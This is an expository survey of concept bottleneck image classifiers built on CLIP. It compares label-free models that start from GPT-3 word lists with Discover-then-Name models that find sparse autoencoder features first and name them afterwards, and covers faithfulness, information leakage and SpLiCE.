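# Concept bottleneck models built from CLIP features that are discovered first and named afterwards

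## Concept bottlenecks, CLIP and sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on concepts people can name, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "black wings" in a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can therefore use the scores to see the reasons for a prediction. Many recent CBMs use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and start from a list of words, usually written by a language model. Another approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring directions in CLIP's image representations, each direction gets the name of the closest word, and a linear classifier learns to predict classes from the resulting concept scores.

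### The original concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction. Training requires images with both a class label and human labels for every concept. On knee X-rays, g estimates ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and f grades the severity of osteoarthritis from them. On a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs, g scores 112 attributes and f picks one of 200 species. With both stages trained together, the model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on the X-rays.

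The design lets users intervene on a prediction by correcting concept scores. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can correct that score and see how the predicted grade changes. This only makes sense if the score tracks bone spurs, so Koh and colleagues measure concept accuracy separately from accuracy on the final task. But even high concept accuracy can be misleading. In the bird data, they used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could get "black wings" right by recognizing a crow from its beak.

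The larger obstacle was that someone had to label every training image for every concept. That is feasible for 112 bird attributes but impractical for the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photographs. CLIP made it possible to avoid this labeling.

### CLIP's shared space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP at OpenAI from an image network and a text network. Both networks output vectors of the same length, called embeddings, which CLIP scales to unit norm. They trained the networks on 400 million images from the internet, paired with the text that accompanied them. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pushed the embeddings of true pairs together and those of all mismatched image-text combinations apart.

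"Toward each other" here means higher cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, and for vectors of unit length it equals the dot product. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs and $y_i$ for the embedding of its text. Training then minimizes, for each image,

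$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

together with the mirror-image term for each text. The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count, and in the finished CLIP it is 0.01. At that setting a lead of just 0.05 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds in favor of a caption by about 150. So the similarity between an image and a text is a comparative measure. A value of 0.27 means little until one knows what other texts score on the same image, or what other images score on the same text.

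CLIP can classify images without further training by embedding the names of the candidate classes as text and choosing the one most similar to the image. With phrases such as "four wheels" or "a red head" in place of class names, the similarity between each phrase and the image gives a concept score.

CLIP's image embeddings occupy one region of the shared space and its text embeddings another. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, with embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. The gap can persist through training because the loss only compares distances. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss comes close to zero once every image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, however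 far away that caption is.

### The label-free pipeline

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used CLIP instead of human labelers, and a language model instead of an expert to pick the concepts. Their method, LF-CBM, is the usual example of a label-free CBM, which takes its concepts from a word list and its scores from a vision-language model.

It begins with GPT-3. For each class the program asks for the most important features for recognizing it, the things most often seen around it, and its superclasses. The prompt contains two worked answers to show the format, and the program runs each prompt twice and pools the results. Five filters then shorten the list. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, they cut 177 concepts to 142:

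| Filter removes a concept if | Examples removed on CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a horse", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| its text similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
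| the bottleneck cannot reproduce its CLIP scores well | "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

Next, CLIP scores every training image on every concept by taking the dot product of the image embedding and the concept's text embedding. These scores are the targets for a linear layer, which learns to produce one number per concept that rises and falls with CLIP's score across the images. The layer sits on the classifier's backbone, the frozen network that turns an image into a vector, and this backbone may differ from CLIP's. To compare the two sets of numbers, Oikarinen and colleagues standardize both, cube every entry so that the highest-scoring images count most, and take the cosine similarity. The last filter in the table drops concepts whose cosine similarity stays below 0.45.

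Finally, a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores, under a penalty that forces all but 25 to 35 of the weights for each class to zero. A concept's contribution to the class score is its own score multiplied by its weight, which makes the explanation easy to read. For one picture of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head". On ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts, the model reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network and 74.35% for the same network with a sparse last layer but no concepts. A fair part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from sparsity rather than from the concepts.

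### What a word list cannot guarantee

Nothing in this procedure ensures that a listed concept is visible in the images, or that the network can detect it. GPT-3 generates the concepts from class names alone, with no access to the images. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that a language model had proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for close-up images of skin lesions. Warmth may well matter to a doctor touching the patient, but a photograph can't show it. CLIP still returns a similarity score for the phrase, as it does for any text, and a classifier can give that score weight.

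The filters are a partial defense. Two of them check whether CLIP responds to a concept and whether the bottleneck can copy that response, but both checks rely on CLIP. The fourth filter deleted "legs" and "long legs" from the CIFAR-10 list as absent from the training data, even though CIFAR-10 is full of horses, deer and dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution pictures, which probably explains the deletion. Because the filter measures CLIP's response, it can remove concepts that are in the images and keep ones that are not.

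Two concept bottleneck models with nearly the same accuracy can base the same prediction on different concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new list of concepts for ImageNet, the resulting model scored 71.89%, almost exactly as before, but the concepts behind individual decisions and their weights could change a good deal.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Discover-then-Name* that the order should be reversed, by finding out what CLIP represents before choosing any words. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) repeats an earlier complaint about concept lists, that people usually write them without regard to the training data or the image encoder, so the encoder may struggle to tell the concepts apart.

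### Why neurons will not do, and what a sparse autoencoder adds

The simplest way to find out what a network represents is to look at the images that activate each neuron. This sometimes works, but it often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

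One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with small networks that had to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, but this seldom does much harm if each input contains only a few of the properties. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far these results carry over to real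 networks. Superposition is also not the only possible cause, since Bricken and colleagues work through a case in which one neuron achieves a lower loss by responding to two things than by responding cleanly to one.

CLIP's training loss is another reason to distrust single coordinates. The loss depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings, so rotating all the embeddings together would leave it unchanged. It therefore favors no particular set of axes, and any meaningful directions in the space need not line up with the coordinates.

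A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. Bricken and colleagues trained one on a small language model, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed the same remedy in parallel, and Rao and colleagues carried it over to CLIP. The SAE is a small network that takes in a vector, re-expresses it through a much larger set of hidden units, and rebuilds it:

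$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} z_j\, p_j$$

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $a$ is the CLIP embedding of an image, a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_E$, with $d$ rows and $h$ columns, converts it into $h$ numbers, where $h$ is much larger than $d$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. The result $z$ holds the activations, so $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active on this image. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors $p_j$, each multiplied by its activation, to give the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. In the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the first term is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations' absolute values, and the positive number λ sets how much it counts. Training adjusts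 $W_E$ and the dictionary vectors to make the loss small over a large collection of images, with no labels and no words. (Bricken and colleagues also include learned constants, or biases, before and after the encoder, which Rao and colleagues leave out.)

The L1 penalty is essential because a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can rebuild the same embedding in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty grows with total activation, so training favors solutions that rebuild each embedding from a few features and leave the rest at exactly zero. For example, the embedding of a dog on a beach might be 0.6 times one dictionary vector plus 0.4 times another. If CLIP composes its embeddings from a large set of directions, using only a few at once, the penalty should push the dictionary vectors toward those directions.

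Rao and colleagues state that sparsity does not guarantee features that correspond to human concepts, though they find that many do. Some features never or rarely activate, and De Santis and colleagues prune these. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores the remaining features by how similar the images that activate each one are to one another, giving more weight to images with stronger activation. A high score means that the images have something in common, but it does not identify what. An SAE does not name its features either, but a dictionary vector for CLIP lies in the same space as the embeddings of words, so one can look up the closest word.

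### Two senses of "faithful", and information leakage

Writers on CBMs use "faithful" in two senses. An explanation is *faithful to the model* if it correctly describes what the network represents and uses. Rao and colleagues mean this when they worry about explanations that sound plausible but misdescribe the network. A concept score is *faithful to the name* if it is high when, and only when, the named thing is in the image. Oikarinen and colleagues mean this when they require each unit of the bottleneck to correspond to its target concept.

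An explanation can be faithful to the model even when its concept scores are unfaithful to their names, and vice versa. Suppose an SAE feature is active on snowy landscapes but is named "skiing", the word closest to its dictionary vector, and a classifier relies on it to recognize mountain huts. An explanation that lists the feature with its activation and weight is faithful to the model, because it gives exactly the quantities that produced the prediction. But for a picture of a hut in an empty snowfield, the explanation will include "skiing" although nobody is skiing, so the score is unfaithful to its name. Now suppose someone trains a separate snow detector on careful human labels and uses it to explain the decisions of a husky classifier that actually responds to harnesses. The detector's score is faithful to its name, but the explanation is wrong about the model.

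A test of whether a concept is faithful to its name can also easily be incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that scored highest on each of their 4,505 ImageNet concepts, and 76.4% of the ratings agreed that the description fit. This is decent evidence that images with very high scores show the named thing, but the test did not cover images that contain the thing and score low, or the middling scores that most images get.

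Those middling scores allow information leakage, in which class information that the concept names don't describe reaches the classifier through the concept scores. For example, "a wheel" might score slightly higher on buses than on trucks for reasons unrelated to wheels, perhaps the color of the paint. The classifier can use that difference, and the explanation will still read "a wheel".

Leakage can be severe when there are many concepts. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues computes its 4,505 concept scores as weighted sums of 2,048 backbone outputs. Unless the sums are badly redundant, a classifier that can use all of them can recover the backbone's outputs in full, whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which random words did about as well as chosen ones. The limit of 25 to 35 weights per class therefore restricts leakage as well as keeping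 explanations short. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed the limit, ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.95% to 74.09%, and in the decision they show, the ten leading concepts accounted for almost none of the result.

An SAE has no built-in protection against this, because its reconstruction loss rewards activations that preserve as much of the embedding as possible, including information that the names assigned later don't capture.

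## The case for discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

Rao and colleagues presented their Discover-then-Name model (DN-CBM) at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. It finds features with an SAE, names them, and then trains a classifier on their activations. The method doesn't use a task's class names to build the bottleneck, and it never queries a language model.

### The argument for the reverse order

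Rao and colleagues object that a language model may propose concepts CLIP cannot detect. Their conference slides give an example by comparing models' explanations of a photograph of a raft. Two rival models, each with a task-specific concept list, had "fun" and "the water is hot to the touch" among the five concepts that contributed most. DN-CBM's top five were "tubing", "rapids", "canoeing", "waves" and "kayaking". Although this is only one photograph, which the researchers chose themselves, it illustrates their objection well.

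CLIP can score any phrase, so even "the water is hot to the touch" is a direction that one can measure in an embedding. Discovering concepts first changes how a direction gets into the bottleneck. A dictionary vector stays useful in training only if it helps to rebuild the embeddings of real images, and a property that no photograph conveys doesn't help with that. The names are added later and don't have to pass this test. Among the explanations that Rao and colleagues print, "truth" appears for a brass memorial plaque and "districts" for a football field, and they judge both to be mistakes. So words for things no camera can record may still turn up in the explanations, as bad names for features that respond to something visible.

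A second advantage is that the same SAE can be reused across datasets. The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues needs a new word list and a new bottleneck layer for every dataset. Rao and colleagues train one SAE per CLIP network, on images that belong to none of their classification tasks, and use it unchanged for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and Places365, a collection of scenes such as harbors and junkyards. They also tried choosing an SAE for each dataset by validation accuracy. The largest gain was 1.7 percentage points, and in a few cases accuracy fell slightly, so sharing an SAE sacrifices little accuracy. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, discussed below, attributes the method's efficiency to this reuse, since only the linear classifier needs training for a new task. Other researchers can reuse the SAEs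 too. For its comparison with earlier methods, *AnyBottle* (2026) took the SAE that Rao and colleagues had released for ViT-B/16, another of CLIP's image networks, and ran it frozen, with its 4,096 features and their names unchanged.

Reusing a feature makes sense only if it means the same thing on new images. Rao and colleagues show the images that most activate a feature in each of the four datasets. Some of the results are impressive, such as the feature named "asleep", which picks out sleeping animals of different species in all four. But they chose these examples from features whose dictionary vectors lie close to the embeddings of their names. Also, some image in a dataset will always activate a feature most, even if no image contains the thing named. CIFAR-10 has no towers, and its top images for "tower" include the head of an ostrich and an airplane seen from the front. Its top images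 for "pupil" include a wheel. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the features track visual resemblance. That may be right, but a user who sees "tower" in the explanation for an ostrich image will have trouble guessing that it refers to a resemblance.

Not using a language model also makes explanations less arbitrary. A label-free CBM's explanation for the same decision can change if GPT-3 generates a new word list, whereas in DN-CBM a different word list can change only the concepts' names.

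Discovering concepts first gives the user less control over what the bottleneck contains. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that a predefined concept set guarantees coverage of its concepts, even though it rules out finding new ones. A radiologist who wants a score for bone spurs can add "bone spur" to a predefined list, but with DN-CBM she has to search the discovered features for one that fits, and she may not find one.

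### Finding the features

The SAE described in the previous section takes as input CLIP's final embedding, which pools information from all parts of the image into one vector. A feature can therefore indicate that an image has something to do with bridges but not where the bridge is. Rao and colleagues use the images, but not the captions, from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. They run CLIP over the images once, save the embeddings and train the SAE on them.

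With ResNet-50, one of the three CLIP image networks they tested, the embedding has 1,024 dimensions and the SAE has 8,192 features. They settled on these values:

| Setting for ResNet-50 | Value chosen | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Features per embedding dimension | 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| L1 coefficient λ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴, 1.5 × 10⁻³, 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 1 × 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁴, 1 × 10⁻³ |
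| Passes through the data (epochs) | 200 | |
| Resampling | every 10 epochs | |

Resampling gives new weights to features that have stopped activating, so they have another chance to become useful. The code that Rao and colleagues released uses a batch size of 4,096 embeddings.

The L1 coefficient affects what a feature is more than any other setting. A higher value leaves fewer features active on each image but makes the reconstruction worse. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, an activation of 0.5 adds only 0.000015 to the loss, so activating a feature at that level lowers the total loss if it reduces the squared error by more than that.

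Rao and colleagues chose among the trained SAEs by testing how well CLIP could classify ImageNet images from each SAE's reconstructions of their embeddings. CLIP classified the images by comparing these reconstructions with the class names. The SAE that scored best had the largest dictionary and the weakest sparsity penalty they tried. This is unsurprising because an SAE scores well if it keeps the information CLIP needs to tell the classes apart, whether or not people can understand its features. The test also made the choice of bottleneck depend slightly on ImageNet, though the bottleneck is otherwise independent of any task.

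Rao and colleagues give two reasons for using an SAE rather than another method that breaks vectors into parts. First, principal component analysis, the standard way to summarize vectors by a few directions, cannot produce more directions than the space has dimensions, so it helps little if CLIP stores more concepts than that. Second, an SAE's dictionary vectors are in the same space as word embeddings, which the naming step relies on.

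### Naming a feature

The vocabulary is a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words, which Rao and colleagues took over from CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method for naming individual neurons. Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $T(v)$ for the CLIP embedding of the word $v$, and $p_j$ for the dictionary vector of feature $j$. The name of the feature is then

$$s_j = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; \cos\left(p_j, T(v)\right)$$

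where "arg max" means the word for which the cosine similarity is highest. With 8,192 features and 20,000 words this takes about 164 million comparisons, which a computer can carry out as one matrix multiplication.

In the paper, equation 4 has "arg min" instead, which would give every feature the word *least* similar to it. This is a misprint, since the surrounding text specifies the closest embedding and a figure caption specifies the highest cosine similarity. Rao and colleagues left it in the conference version, and it also appears in a January 2026 summary by one of them, Sweta Mahajan. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) restates the rule with a maximum.

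Rao and colleagues use the dictionary vector because it is what the decoder adds when the feature is active. If feature $j$ is active and every other feature is zero, the decoder outputs $z_j p_j$, which points in the same direction as $p_j$ however strong the activation is. They treat this output as the embedding of an image that contains only that concept, and look for the word that CLIP would match to it. Cosine similarity is the natural measure because CLIP's training used it to match images with captions. They reason that if the SAE has split embeddings into separate concepts, each dictionary vector should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP would predict in the caption. They still call it surprising that the dictionary vectors line up with words as well as they do.

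The picture of an image with only one concept in it needs a small correction. In their slides, Rao and colleagues include the biases that the paper omits, and the SAE is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_j z_j\, p_j + b_d$$

Here $a$ is again the image embedding, $\hat{a}$ is its reconstruction, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants that the SAE learns. When only feature $j$ is active, the decoder outputs $z_j p_j + b_d$. So $p_j$ is the change that the feature makes to the fixed starting point $b_d$, and the name describes that change rather than a complete embedding.

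A feature's name may also fail to match the images that activate it, because the name depends on the decoder and the activation depends on the encoder, which has separate weights. Training for reconstruction encourages the two to work together, but the loss doesn't require them to match. A feature could have a dictionary vector close to "bridge" and still be active on some images without bridges. Its score would then be unfaithful to its name in the sense defined earlier, and looking up the closest word would not reveal this because the lookup uses no images. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and concluded that the core ideas hold up, though less well than the original results suggest, and that many active features do not fit their names.

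One can also name a feature from the images that activate it. *Concepts from Representations* keeps the SAE but gives the top images for each feature to a multimodal language model, which summarizes what they have in common. Naming then requires both images and a language model.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, with three dimensions instead of 1,024 and two words instead of 20,000. All vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product.

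A feature has the dictionary vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The word "fence" has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and "bridge" has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The similarities are

$$\cos(p, \text{fence}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.80$$

$$\cos(p, \text{bridge}) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

and the feature gets the name "bridge". (With the misprinted formula it would be "fence".)

Suppose an image activates the feature at 0.5. The decoder adds 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.4, 0.3, 0) to the reconstruction. If the classifier gives this feature a weight of 1.2 for the class "river", the feature adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the score for "river", and the explanation shows "bridge +0.6".

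If we remove "bridge" from the vocabulary, the closest remaining word is "fence", and the same image now gets the explanation "fence +0.6". The dictionary vector, activation, weight and prediction do not change. Something similar happens with real features. When Rao and colleagues removed the word "bridge", they got "prague" and "lisbon" in its place.

The accuracy of DN-CBM's classifier is therefore no evidence that the names are right, because shuffling all 8,192 of them would leave every prediction unchanged. In the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, a badly chosen word changes the concept score itself, because the word's text embedding sets the targets that the score must match. A bad name in DN-CBM affects only how the reader interprets the score, so the names need to be tested separately.

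### Training the classifier

For the third stage, Rao and colleagues freeze both CLIP and the SAE and train a linear classifier on labeled images. The score of class $k$ is

$$t_k(x) = \sum_j \omega_{kj}\, z_j(x)$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on image $x$ and $\omega_{kj}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class. Training minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(t(x), y\right) + \lambda_2 \lVert \omega \rVert_1$$

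The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the correct class $y$. The second is an L1 penalty on the weights, which pushes many of them toward zero. The classifier has no bias term, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the explanation is faithful to the classifier in this strict sense.

The length of the explanation depends on the penalty weight $\lambda_2$. Rao and colleagues tried 0, 0.1 and 1 and kept the classifier with the best validation accuracy. Zero means no penalty, and choosing by accuracy does not favor short explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues instead capped the number of weights per class. A looser limit can allow more information leakage. Rao and colleagues did test the effect of being stricter by counting how many concepts it takes on average to reach 90% of the class score. They found that this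 number becomes very low with a small loss of accuracy.

Each explanation is a list of words with their contributions. For a photograph of a crosswalk, the largest were "street" (1.26), "intersection" (0.75), "chinatown" (0.70) and "sunlight" (0.48). For a junkyard, they were "corrosion" (1.70), "car" (1.12), "toaster" (0.83), "van" (0.63) and "abandoned" (0.57). Most of these are sensible. Rao and colleagues read "toaster" as a comparison prompted by the corroded surfaces in the picture, and think the model relies partly on what a scene looks like. That reading is generous, because the list would look the same if the feature responded to worn metal in general and "toaster" was the closest word available.

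Averaging the contributions over all images of a class gives an explanation of the class as a whole. The vocabulary contains many class names, and Rao and colleagues do not filter them out, because their bottleneck is built independently of any task and assumes no knowledge of the classes. As a result, "cliffs" is among the top concepts for the class "cliff", and "harbor" is among those for "harbor". A model that recognizes a harbor by its harbor feature may be accurate, but naming that feature explains very little. Oikarinen and colleagues delete such concepts from their lists before training.

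### Early sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Rao and colleagues cite a concurrent 2024 experiment that also trained an SAE on CLIP, but studied the features without building a classifier on them. The researcher trained on ImageNet and read an inner layer of a larger CLIP network. About 26 features were active on a typical image. Some responded to abstract things, such as animals eating other animals or the period of the First World War. One responded to Italy, and its top images included a dog photo watermarked with an Italian web address. But the vast majority of the features belonged to a cluster that was rarely active and fit no particular kind of image, and a dictionary a quarter of the size gave much the same result.

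The researcher also tried to explain features by comparing them with the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names. This failed completely, though the researcher spent less than a day on it. One reason may be that the features came from a layer inside the network, where vectors are not yet in the space that CLIP shares with text. DN-CBM uses CLIP's final embeddings, which are in that space.

Another experiment, from June 2024, used final embeddings, 1.4 million images and a far bigger dictionary of 163,840 features. Only about 58,000 features, or 35%, were ever active. To see what a feature did, the experimenters added its direction to the embedding of a neutral picture and had an image generator draw the result. In a random sample of 200 features, a human reviewer judged that 88% of the drawings clearly showed the change. A language model named the features after looking at these drawings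 and at the images that activated each feature most, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 names as good or great. Describing a feature well was therefore harder than using it to produce a visible effect, even when the language model had pictures to work from.

In a follow-up with 5 million more varied images and 81,920 features, about a quarter of the features were never active. Around 60 were active on an average image, and several of them often seemed to stand for the same thing, such as a cat. The experimenters concluded that these near-duplicates represented slightly different versions of the subject and that a sparser SAE would merge them. If so, a single word describes each feature poorly, since several features would share the word "cat" and none would mean just that.

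### Coarse concepts and inherited correlations

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE finds features for objects, colors, shapes, places and associations, but no very fine ones, such as the parts of a bird's body. It therefore largely misses bird attributes like the "black wings" of Koh and colleagues. When Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate land birds from water birds, the bird features it relied on had names like "sparrow", "crow" and "gull", which are kinds of bird rather than parts of one. In their slides, the explanation for a bee-eater, a colorful bird with a long curved bill, begins with "gentoo" (a penguin, 3.44), "parrot" (2.63), "sparrow" (1.10) and "crow" (0.88). These names indicate that the bee-eater is a bird, but not how it differs from other birds.

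They blame the size and nature of CC3M. This is plausible, since an SAE trained on a few million general web pictures is unlikely to learn a feature for the shape of a bird's bill, but it may not be the whole explanation. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, more than a tenth of its total, yet the dog features still tended to mix breeds in the experiment that trained on ImageNet.

The other admitted weakness comes from CLIP itself. If CLIP has learned to associate two things, an SAE trained on its embeddings will probably have the same association. In one example from the paper, DN-CBM misclassified an indoor bus station as an airport terminal, and "plane" was among the top concepts although the picture had no plane. In another, it misclassified a lagoon as a natural lake, and "canoeing" was the top concept although nobody was canoeing. Rao and colleagues suggest that canoes are common in pictures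 of lakes and that either CLIP or their own model picked up the connection. They leave the problem to future research.

These errors can be read as support for the method. A person who sees "plane" in the explanation correctly learns that the classifier relied on a feature connected with airports, and can see how the mistake came about. In a clearer case, DN-CBM classified a picture of a water jug as a lemon, and the leading concepts were "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons", which fits the large lemon in the image. But the reader cannot tell from the word "plane" alone whether CLIP wrongly detected a plane or whether the feature responds to waiting halls and has the wrong name. A fault in CLIP would need a different repair from a fault in the naming.

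### The proposal to scale up

To make the concepts less coarse, Rao and colleagues propose training a much larger, "foundational" SAE on a dataset the size of CLIP's own, which is more than a hundred times larger than CC3M. This SAE would have hundreds of thousands or even millions of features. They expect it to help most with fine-grained classification, and they were still recommending it in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives the idea some support. It reports that sparsity and a large number of features most strongly influenced whether a feature responded to a single kind of thing.

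A larger dictionary would also need a larger vocabulary. With a million features and 20,000 words, each word would have to name 50 features on average, and the explanations would lose the fine distinctions that the extra features had captured. Rao and colleagues suggest better vocabularies, such as ones suited to the SAE's training images. More features would not by themselves fix spurious correlations, since an SAE that reproduces CLIP's embeddings more exactly will also reproduce more of CLIP's mistakes.

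The group seems to have kept working on the idea. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics profile *Sukrut Rao (PhD Student)* lists an ECCV 2026 paper titled "CFM: Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model for Vision".

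## The case for choosing the words first

A larger SAE would supply more features, but each would need a name. Fixing a list of words before decomposing any image avoids the naming step. The user decides which words to include, each unit of the bottleneck corresponds to one of them, and no later lookup can attach the wrong name. The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues already starts from words, which GPT-3 generates, but the list can just as well come from image captions or the most common English words.

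### Meaning and control from the start

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) argues that attaching meanings to directions found inside a network is difficult and makes the resulting explanations unreliable. SpLiCE avoids this by describing each image with concepts chosen in advance.

*CFM* (2026), the follow-up listed on Rao's profile, shows how naming features after discovering them can go wrong. It uses an SAE whose features come in nested groups, from coarse to fine. A fine feature's dictionary vector holds only what that feature adds to its broader parents, so looking up the closest word often gives a wrong name, such as "Inspiron", a line of laptops. *CFM* addresses this by adding the parents' vectors before the lookup, but a model built on words doesn't need the lookup because its concepts already have names.

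Choosing the words first also gives users the control over concepts that DN-CBM gives up. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) go further and let users add or delete concepts for a single image without retraining. Adding correct attributes to the concepts chosen for bird photographs raised classification accuracy.

Having the right word on the list makes its score easy to check, though the score can still be wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues restricted their method to 312 bird attributes that people had labeled, and it reached a concept accuracy of 60.5% without training on those labels. A concept bottleneck model trained on the labels reached 71.6%.

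### Word lists without a language model

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected noun phrases from several sets of image captions and filtered them down to about five million. For each image, their program retrieves the 2,048 phrases closest to its CLIP embedding, rebuilds the embedding from a few of them, and picks the class name closest to the result. This method reached 62.70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.88% for CLIP used directly. With the list of concepts GPT-3 wrote for the label-free CBM, it reached 59.18%.

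This is weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because the GPT-3 list has only about 4,000 entries, while the shortest mined list, which gave 61.52%, has 45,000. Bhalla and colleagues also got worse results when they replaced their own vocabulary with one written by a language model. Mined words are clearly good enough that a language model isn't needed, but it is less clear whether they are better than a language model's words when the lists are the same length.

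### SpLiCE: an image as a sum of words

SpLiCE writes the CLIP embedding of an image as a weighted sum of word embeddings, with few words and no negative weights. The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web that was used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates (terms whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9) and two-word terms whose embeddings were very close to the average of their two words' embeddings. From the remaining terms, they took the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word terms.

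The modality gap is an obstacle, because a sum of words with positive weights cannot get close to the image embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding $\mu_{\text{img}}$, estimated on a set of everyday photographs, from every image embedding, and the average word embedding $\mu_{\text{con}}$ from every word embedding. They then rescale everything to length 1. With $a$ for the image embedding, $T(v_j)$ for the embedding of word $j$ and $u(x) = x/\lVert x \rVert_2$ for the rescaling,

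$$z = u(a - \mu_{\text{img}}), \qquad c_j = u(T(v_j) - \mu_{\text{con}})$$

Before the correction, the average similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. Afterwards all three averages were zero. To check that the correction doesn't discard anything important, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image. The resulting terms were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe web photographs in general.

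What one would like is the smallest set of words that rebuilds $z$ to a given accuracy. Searching all possible sets is impractical, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem for each image:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the word vectors $c_j$, and $w$ holds one weight per word. The two terms serve the same purposes as in the SAE's loss, but here the dictionary is fixed and only the weights vary, so there is nothing to train. The program adds $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to $Cw$ and rescales the result to get back to an ordinary CLIP embedding.

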